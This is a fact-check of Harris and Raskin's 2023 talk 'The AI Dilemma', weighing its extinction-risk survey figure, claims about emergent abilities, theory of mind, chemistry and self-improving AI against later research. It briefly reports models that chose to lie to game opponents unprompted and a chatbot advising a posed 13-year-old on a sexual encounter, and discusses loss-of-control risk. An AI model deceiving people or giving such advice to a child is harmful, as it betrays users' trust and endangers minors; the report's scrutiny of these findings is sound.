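# Harris and Raskin's 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma": its claims and predictions checked against events

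## The talk and the claims that can be checked

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk of a little over an hour about the dangers of releasing new artificial intelligence systems too quickly. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave it to an invited audience in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Their nonprofit had until then worked mainly on the harms of social media. They argued that a handful of companies were racing to release AI models to the public before anyone understood what the models could do. They supported this argument with figures about the state of AI at the time and with forecasts, several of which had dates attached.

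### The speakers and the audience

Harris worked as a design ethicist at Google in the early 2010s, where he wrote a presentation on how products compete for people's attention. The presentation spread widely, and in 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin and Randima Fernando, according to the Center's *Impact and Story*. He then appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Harris says on his website that more than 100 million people have seen it. Raskin trained as a mathematician and physicist and helped found Mozilla Labs. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which works on translating animal communication, according to the Center's *Aza Raskin*. He uses AI for that work, and he told the San Francisco audience that he loved much about the technology.

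Harris says he did not take the risk from AI seriously until January 2023. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled going to a conference in about 2015 held by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. People there worried about AI, and he now says he was wrong not to take the risk seriously. By his account, he changed his mind some weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, when friends who had gone to work at AI labs phoned him. They said that a large jump in capabilities was coming and that the race between the companies was out of control, and they wanted his help in raising the alarm. In March 2026 he told another podcast, The Great Simplification, that the callers were already talking about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. After the calls, he and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and turned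 the results into a presentation.

These fuller versions of the story date from three years after the event, and Harris does not name the callers. But the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (May 2023) already described people inside the companies bringing their concerns to the Center. In the talk itself, Harris compared the experience to getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

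Harris and Raskin showed their slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). Harris has since said they also showed them to national security officials. The San Francisco showing became famous. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers, and the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes the audience as "leading technologists and decision-makers".

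Five days later, on 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). The examples in the talk therefore come from earlier systems, chiefly GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The Center released the talk as a podcast on 24 March and as a video on 5 April. The video had passed 1.6 million views by 11 May and had 3.39 million by April 2024. Harris and Raskin gave a version of the talk again in May 2023 at Summit at Sea, a shipboard conference. An unnamed source told The Daily Beast that the presentation also prompted a tweet about ChatGPT by the US senator Chris Murphy.

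### One method for everything

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers have it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of writing, and after each guess they adjust the numbers inside the program (its parameters, or weights) to make the next guess a little better. A program that predicts well enough can also answer questions, because an answer usually follows a question. OpenAI's *GPT-4* describes that model's first stage of training the same way. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning with human feedback, the company used people's judgements of the model's answers to steer it towards what users want. Harris likened this stage to training a dog with a clicker.

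Raskin's central idea was that this recipe now worked on more than words. When he was at college, he said, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate fields with separate textbooks. In 2017 researchers invented the transformer, a design for AI models simple enough, by his estimate, to write in about 200 lines of code. With it, a developer can treat almost any data as a language. An image becomes a row of small patches, and the model learns to predict the missing patch. Sound becomes a string of tiny units. Raskin said DNA and brain scans could be treated the same way.

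He drew two consequences. An improvement in one field now carries over to all the others, so that researchers who once made gains of two or three per cent in their own corners are, in Harris's phrase, all "contributing to one curve". And a model can translate between kinds of data as it translates between French and English. Raskin asked the audience to see a run of seemingly unrelated results as one big demonstration:

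- A model drew a picture from a written request for "Google soup", with a plastic mascot melting in the bowl.
- Another reconstructed what people were looking at from scans of their brains.
- A third worked out from Wi-Fi signals alone how many people were in a room and how they were standing.
- GPT found a weakness in the code of an email server and wrote a program to exploit it.

The field had no single name for such systems, so the speakers called them "Gollems", from the initials of "generative large language multi-modal model". "Multi-modal" means handling several kinds of data. Harris linked the name to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. He meant that the models had gained capacities nobody had built into them, not that they had minds or goals of their own.

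The name "Gollem-class" fits some of the models in the talk better than others. ChatGPT, the one most listeners would have used, handled only text at the time. Models that took in both text and images were just reaching the public. The Conversation's *Evolution not revolution* gives the example of Microsoft's Kosmos-1, released a few weeks before GPT-4. In March 2023, the name described where the field was heading as much as the models already in use.

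### From social media to a race to deploy

Harris and Raskin start from three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. Raskin's example was that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until cameras were mass-produced. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and none of them can stop it alone.

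The speakers used social media as their worked example. They called it humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a fairly simple AI system chose which post or video each user saw next. The system's makers wanted only to maximise engagement. Harris said the results included addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans and a "breakdown of democracy". He granted that the promised benefits were real, but said people had argued over the separate harms and missed the race for attention that produced them. By the time they noticed, he said, elections, journalism and childhood all depended on the platforms, a dependence the speakers called "entanglement".

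The talk called generative AI the "second contact", this time with AI that creates content rather than curating it. The harms Harris listed were automated cyberattacks, blackmail, scams and what he called "reality collapse". Raskin added a thought experiment named AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. In it, two copies of a model each try to get the other to speak well of a secret topic, and they play millions of rounds until they persuade better than any person. He said companies would now compete for intimacy, and the one whose chatbot became a user's closest companion would win.

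Harris and Raskin's evidence for a race was mostly about speed. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was building its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. Snapchat had just added a chatbot to its app, which was popular with teenagers, and Raskin tested it by posing as a girl about to turn 13 who was going away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot said the trip sounded fun and gave advice about candles and music for her first sexual experience. Harris also said that people building AI outnumbered those working on its safety by 30 to one.

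Despite their alarm, the speakers asked to selectively slow the public release of large language models, and Harris said outright that they were not calling for a stop to research or to building AI. Under their proposal, companies would have to show that a model was safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, rather than leaving citizens to prove it dangerous. Raskin passed on two further proposals, that developers should know who is getting access to a model and that they should be liable for the damage if it leaks. He also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the labs and safety experts, like the panel that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

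They expected the objection that America would then lose to China. Harris replied that reckless releases would themselves make America lose, because they would leave its society incoherent. He also said the Chinese government was holding back its own models because it could not control their output. The speakers added that China often followed American work closely, with help from openly available models. Raskin gave the example of a Facebook model that had leaked online within days of its release to researchers. On this view, slower releases in the United States would slow China too. That argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to follow American work, and the speakers offered little evidence that they would, beyond what researchers had told them.

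### The extinction figure

Early on, Harris told the audience that they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Raskin explained the fear that an AI will outgrow human intelligence, improve itself, and carry out a badly worded request with fatal results. He called this a real concern.

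The first statistic in the talk, about five minutes in, was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. Harris repeated it about 45 minutes later, at the end of his case against the companies. The transcript in Touch the Future's *The Ai Dilemma* shows that the released video also opens with it, in a clip placed before Wozniak's introduction.

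The speakers could fairly answer that they used the number to show how the people who build AI see its risks. If those people fear it that much, the public has reason to want it released with care. But the number concerns loss of control, and the speakers' remedy, slower public release, would not do much about that. It would protect teenagers on Snapchat and the targets of scams, while leaving the labs free to keep building the systems that the survey question was about.

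### The claims and how to judge them

The table lists the claims the argument most depends on. The wording follows the transcript in The Singju Post. The Center for Humane Technology repeats the extinction figure, in nearly the same words, as the first takeaway on its podcast page.

| Exact words | Speaker | Date implied | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" (of human extinction) | Harris | March 2023 | Fact about 2023 |
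| "No one can actually predict when that'll happen" (a growing model gains a new skill) | Raskin | March 2023 | Fact about 2023 |
| "developed almost the strategy level of a nine-year-old" (in working out what others think) | Uncertain | November 2022 | Fact about 2023 |
| "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" | Harris | March 2023 | Fact about 2023 |
| "these gollem class AIs can make themselves stronger" | Raskin | March 2023 | Fact about 2023 |
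| "probably 100% of these tests this year" (competition mathematics) | Raskin | End of 2023 | Dated forecast |
| "this is the year that all content-based verification breaks" | Raskin | End of 2023 | Dated forecast |
| "2024 will be the last human election" | Raskin | Elections after 2024 | Dated forecast |
| "it will become better than any known human at persuasion" (AlphaPersuade) | Raskin | None | Open-ended warning |
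| "it'll be race to intimacy" | Raskin | None | Open-ended warning |

Content-based verification means confirming who someone is by voice, face or documents alone. It is uncertain who made the nine-year-old claim, because the transcript's speaker labels are unreliable at that point. The transcript also has small wording errors. For example, The Singju Post prints "syndication based" where Touch the Future has "authentication based", which fits the sentence. No quotation in the table depends on a doubtful word.

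We judge each claim first by what the speaker said, including any explanation he gave on the spot. Raskin, for example, explained "the last human election" by saying that people might remain as figureheads while the side with more computing power won, so we treat that explanation as part of the forecast. Words such as "all" and "no one" count as well. A talk is looser than a paper, but these speakers were addressing people with the power to act on what they heard.

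Claims about 2023 must also be checked against the evidence available in March 2023. The Center's YouTube page for the video, also titled *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), makes this easier by listing sources. Their quality is mixed. The extinction figure comes from a survey of AI researchers, the passage on new skills from a research paper, and the nine-year-old comparison from a news article. Overstating a source is a fault even if later events bear out the claim, but accurately reporting the best evidence available at the time is not, even if later work overturns it.

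This report checks the forecasts against events up to December 2026. It labels some "not yet due" because their dates have not come, and others "too vague to test" because they don't specify an outcome that would show whether they were right.

Harris has suggested a gentler standard. In 2026 he said the talk had tried to show that "we could predict the future" of AI from the companies' incentives. He said of his earlier warnings about social media that nobody could have foreseen every detail, but that the direction was knowable. When a forecast is right about direction but wrong about date or extent, both findings matter, because a listener in March 2023 deciding how fast to act needed the date as well as the direction.

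## Did half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

Harris cited a real number but described it inaccurately. Half of the people who answered one question in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of the outcome it described, but only 162 people answered it, and the outcome was broader than extinction. The same question got almost the same result in a much larger survey in 2023.

### The 2022 survey

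The number comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They answered months before ChatGPT was released, so they were not reacting to it.

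Three of the questions bear on Harris's claim:

- The control question asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.
- The general question asked about the same outcome from "future AI advances", whatever the cause. The median answer was 5%.
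- The long-run question told people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5%. Some 48% of respondents gave it 10% or more, and 25% gave it zero.

Harris spoke of extinction through a failure to control AI, so his figure matches the control question, which AI Impacts put to a random part of the sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 162 people answered that question, half of whom is 81 people. The general question received 149 answers and the long-run question 559.

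The median probability for losing control of AI was twice the median for the general question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the gap could be due to chance. Or respondents may have judged the more specific scenario more likely because it fitted their picture of an AI disaster, a common error called the representativeness heuristic.

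The 2023 round suggests that the gap between the two questions is smaller than the medians make it look. The medians that year were again 10% on the control question and 5% on the general one, but the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more were close, at 51% and 47%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more.

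### What the talk changed

Harris said "50% of AI researchers", but the survey supports that claim only for half of the respondents to one question. He also left out disempowerment and mentioned only extinction.

Leaving out disempowerment was more misleading. Humanity might be permanently disempowered but still alive, with machines making every important decision. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between literal extinction and other outcomes of similar gravity. She writes that there is some evidence the extinction share is low, and that people can be misled when the results are summarized as a "risk of extinction".

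Calling respondents "researchers" is a shorthand that most reporters use with polls, and it does little harm if the sample represents the field. AI Impacts also made it easy to overlook how small the group was, because its results page gives the medians for the control and general questions without the number of answers.

Two weeks after the talk, Harris and Raskin repeated the figure in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) is more accurate than the talk in two respects, because it restores in brackets the words about disempowerment that the talk omitted and refers to "half of those surveyed". But it attributes the answer to half of "over 700" people, although only 162 answered the control question. It also calls them researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although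 AI Impacts sampled conference authors regardless of where they worked.

In an interview with Harris and Raskin that spring, the NBC anchor Lester Holt gave a more accurate version of the claim, which would have been almost as striking in the talk. He said that nearly half of the AI researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That is a fair summary of the 48% on the long-run question, which more than three times as many people had answered as the question used in the talk.

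### The "4% response rate"

Critics soon noticed how few people had answered the question. The writer Mathias Sundin, in a post of 9 May 2023, treated the statistic as a factoid, an invented or assumed statement that people present as fact. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim on her blog and was not convinced. The 162 respondents were 3.8% of the 4,271 researchers contacted, so critics charged that the question had a 4% response rate.

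The charge that people declined to answer the control question is wrong because it counts those who never saw it. AI Impacts had more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it gave most of them to random subsets of respondents. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Some complain that the numbers are small, but Grace replies that a random subset gives an unbiased picture of everyone who took the survey, and that respondents gave similar answers to several versions of the question.

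A random sample of 162 people is small but still useful. If the sample is evenly split, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162, or 3.9 percentage points, and the usual margin of error is about twice that, or 8 points. The true share would then probably lie between 42% and 58%.

That margin covers only chance variation among people willing to take the survey. It doesn't account for the 83% who did not reply or for those who gave up part-way. In 2022, the round Harris quoted, only 73% of respondents finished. Grace argues in the FAQ that drop-outs can hardly matter because 95% finished, but that figure is from the 2023 survey.

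Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the long-run question, and about 268 of those put the chance at 10% or more. In the worst case, where the other 179 would all have given less, the share falls from 48% to 36%. Nobody has shown that the people who left were all unconcerned. Still, Grace's defence is much stronger for the 2023 survey than for the survey behind the talk.

AI Impacts has decent evidence that worried researchers being keener to take part did not greatly skew the results. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the group paid people to take part. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. However, this evidence supports a median of at least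 5%, which is a weaker claim than Harris's.

### Objections to the questions

Some critics object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also disliked being told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

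Grace replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about extinction, because it is important to know whether most of them consider it a concern. In the FAQ she adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the long-run question, but the wording of the control question, which Harris used, contains no such assumption. His refusal to take part may matter more, since it removed a sceptic from the results. Grace acknowledges that some people decline to take part because of their opinions, but she thinks they are few.

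Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying the mechanism, the AI's abilities or the time frame. Grace responds to this type of objection in her FAQ that guessing is unavoidable, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its effects. She adds that even rough guesses from researchers disprove the common belief that nobody in the field is worried.

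That is a good answer to the claim that experts see no danger, but it does little to support the 10% figure. Grace and colleagues warn that such forecasts change with the wording of the question. They cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of other rare events. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, and says the effect has been seen only once.

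### The aeroplane

The New York Times essay opens by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. Raskin used the same comparison on NBC. When Holt asked for his own estimate of the risk, he said he didn't know.

The plane comparison makes one point well, that the burden of proof should fall on the company. A passenger who heard this warning from half the engineers would refuse to board without waiting for the other half to agree or asking to see the calculations. The airline would have to show that the plane was safe, as Harris and Raskin wanted AI companies to do before releasing a model.

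The plane comparison fails as a guide to the odds. Aircraft engineers are judging a machine that exists, and they can draw on test flights and records of past crashes. The ESPAI respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had designed, with no deadline for the disaster. They had published papers in the field, but they were not the engineers of any particular system. The essay also leaves out the potential benefits of AI. On the long-run question, the median respondent in 2022 gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one.

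### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after the talk. It wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results of both rounds in October 2025, after peer review.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Gave 10% or more | Answers in 2023 | Gave 10% or more |
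|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 50% | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | Not given (median 5%) | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |

The control question got the same answer from four times as many people, very few of whom dropped out. This is the strongest evidence in Harris's favour. The share was below half on every other wording, and it fell by ten points in a year on the long-run question. Some researchers may have become less worried. Unconcerned people may also have left the 2022 survey early, which would have raised that year's figure. It would be accurate to say that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

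Harris had chosen the wording with the highest result. Grace and colleagues list several other surveys from before the talk, which had less dramatic results. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 and found a median estimate of a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

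The lowest figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The experts' figure is uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5% to 10%. The question covered only literal extinction and set a deadline, both of which would lower the answers. It is closer to Harris's wording than ESPAI's questions are, and the results give his claim little support.

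*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London survey run in June and July 2024. One open question asked researchers for the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

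These answers do not contradict ESPAI's, since a researcher can see a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry more about fraud next year. But they don't suggest a profession in which half the engineers expect a serious risk of a crash. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also had a low response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the people they invited, well below ESPAI's rate.

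Part of the explanation may be that researchers hold both views at once. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field thinks this suggests that scepticism comes partly from not having encountered the arguments. An equally plausible explanation is that people who find the arguments unpersuasive do not study them.

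Newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran another ESPAI round in 2024, and in October 2025 its FAQ listed the results as "coming soon". It had still not published them by June 2026, so the latest ESPAI numbers on extinction date from October 2023, before most of the progress that might have changed researchers' minds.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, and without the new survey's sample and exact wording, the rise deserves little weight. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is.

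### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the people building the most advanced systems have since given starker warnings than any in the survey. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026); the ESPAI control question had no deadline. The same month, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

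These people are much closer to the engineers in the aeroplane comparison than researchers who publish conference papers are. But they chose to speak, so their statements cannot show what share of their colleagues agree. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human control, and asked the US government to support tools for slowing it. They did not give a probability of extinction, and the list of signatures does not show how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign.

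## What the talk said the new models could do

Harris and Raskin drew their examples of AI's new abilities from recent research, some of it public for only a few weeks. The figures they quoted mostly match the papers, but the experiments often measured something narrower than the speakers described. One of the most striking results was later revised sharply downwards by its author.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

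Raskin showed how well two families of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, did arithmetic as they grew. The smaller models couldn't do it, "and at some point, boom", the larger ones could. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains a matching example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Knowing the size at which one family improved would not have let anyone predict the size for the other, which supports Raskin's remark that no one could predict when the jump would happen.

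His second example was less accurate. He said models trained to answer questions only in English had suddenly started answering them in Persian. Wei and colleagues list Persian question-answering among the sudden gains, but they don't describe any English-only training. The models had learned to predict text, and the testers gave them two worked examples before each question. Harris then quoted Jeff Dean of Google as saying there were few compelling explanations for why such abilities emerge. The line comes from the same paper, which Dean wrote with 15 others.

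The best-known challenge came the month after the talk. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the chance *p* of getting a single digit right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, for example as *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all *L* digits of an answer right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. Here is how that works for five imaginary models of increasing size and a five-digit answer:

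| Model | Each digit right | Average wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| B | 40% | 3 | 1% |
| C | 60% | 2 | 8% |
| D | 80% | 1 | 33% |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The models improve steadily, each making one fewer mistake than the last. But a tester who gives marks only for perfect answers sees scores near zero until model C, when they jump. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because model A would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions.

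Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic performance improved gradually instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden gains other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

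Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in their 2022 paper. They warned that strict scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual improvement, because a model scores nothing until it gives the right option the highest probability, however much that probability has already risen. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that this work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

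The leap is real for users whatever its cause, since a calculator that gets four digits out of five right is useless. The scoring dispute matters to whether developers could see the leap coming, and on that point Raskin's "no one" soon needed qualifying. Five days after the talk, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described forecasting GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems from much smaller models, though it added that some abilities remained hard to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task so that the jump appeared earlier. In some cases they could then predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which gives developers only a short warning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes such abilities as difficult to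 foresee from smaller models. All these methods also require a developer to know which ability to test for.

### Theory of mind

The speakers showed a graph comparing GPT's "strategy level" to that of children. They put it at age four in 2020, seven by January 2022, and almost nine by November 2022. The last two ages come from *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023).

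Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models two tests that psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. A child with theory of mind knows that Sam will expect chocolate and that John will look in the basket. Kosinski's assistants wrote 20 new stories of each type so that the models could not have memorised the answers. A model passed a story only if it correctly answered three questions about it and three more about a version with the details swapped. GPT-3.5, the November 2022 model, passed 93% of the stories.

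The result did not last, even in Kosinski's own work. He revised the paper within weeks of the talk, and again after reviewers asked for stories in which the character is *not* mistaken, for example because Sam has looked inside the bag. Without such stories, a model could pass by assuming that the character is always wrong. The final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024.

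| Version | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 93%, like nine-year-olds | Not yet released |
| March 2023 | 90%, like seven-year-olds | 95% |
| Final | 20% | 75%, like six-year-olds |

The ages were unreliable from the start. In Kosinski's March revision, the January 2022 model still scored 70% but was now said to match six-year-olds instead of seven-year-olds, so the age depended on the comparison with children as well as on the model. The fall to 20% was also partly due to strict scoring, since a model now had to answer 16 questions correctly to pass one task. If the answers were independent, a model that got about 90% of them right would pass only about 20% of the tasks. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been better at these tasks than its final score suggests, but it did not perform at the level of a nine-year-old.

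Harris and Raskin couldn't have known about the revisions, but they could have known about Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which came out three weeks before the talk. Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average, just as a machine that knows its times tables but fails at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply.

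Later work suggests that the failures had more than one cause. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, gave models the transparent-container story and spelled out one step at a time. GPT-4 got about 20% right with no step spelled out, 40% when the story stated that the character looked at the container, and 90% when it stated that she recognised what was inside. So GPT-4 could reason about her belief once it was told what she had seen. GPT-3.5, the model in the talk, rose only to 54%, barely better than guessing.

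Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's changes and tested them on GPT-5, Claude and other models that reason in writing before they answer. The models handled most of them but kept failing two, in which a returning character could see where the object was. Claude called one of these a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the classic task but was wrong here. De Haan and colleagues think the models struggle to picture the scene, though Claude's remark also fits Ullman's suspicion that models recognise the type of puzzle and reason no further.

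None of these tests measures strategy, the word the speakers used. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman 2026) comes closer. It uses a game in which a model must decide whether to spend resources to share information with a teammate, ask for information, or stay silent, depending on what each player knows. Models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they had to act without first reasoning in writing. Newer ones matched people at tracking what others knew, but still failed to recognise their own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on every part of the game, and some chose to lie to opponents without being told to. Models now have the strategic ability that Harris and Raskin described in March 2023, but the evidence the speakers gave at the time was weak.

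### Research-grade chemistry

Harris said that researchers had discovered "last week" that Gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that ChatGPT was better at it than many AIs built for chemistry. The speakers named no source. The closest match is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, a paper from February 2023 that compares GPT-3 with specialised chemistry models.

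If that is the source, "silently" is unfair. In Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit's workshop version, *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples from the task. The result was competitive with existing methods on three case studies. They used GPT-3, not the ChatGPT that the public had. The chemistry involved answering questions about properties such as solubility, which the model often did better than specialised models trained on large datasets, according to the University of Jena's *GPT-3 for Chemical Research*.

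The talk exaggerated a surprising result. OpenAI had not built GPT-3 for chemistry, but a few examples were enough to make it useful to chemists. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2024. The model could predict whether a compound dissolves, but that is far from enough to make a weapon. The work therefore does not support Harris's next claim, that the release of ChatGPT had given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas.

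OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one Harris was describing, was more cautious. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) concluded that access to the model alone was not enough for someone to develop such weapons, but that the model could make relevant information easier to find than a search engine would. The risk has grown since. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that several models answered expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Harris spoke as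 if the danger had already arrived, about two years before developers came to take it seriously.

### "AI makes stronger AI"

Raskin said the field had "just crossed a very important threshold", because Gollems could now make themselves stronger. His first piece of evidence was a paper in which a model produced its own training data. His description roughly fits *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a Google model answer each question many times, took the most common answer as correct, and trained the model on the reasoning that led to it. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 74% to 82%. The model improved without human-written answers, but people designed and ran the process, and the paper does not show that a model can repeat it indefinitely.

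The second paper was almost certainly *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Madaan, Shypula and colleagues, 2023), which reported that models could make more than 25% of a set of programming-contest solutions over 2.5 times faster. Raskin got the figures right and told the audience that the method had not yet "fully been applied to itself".

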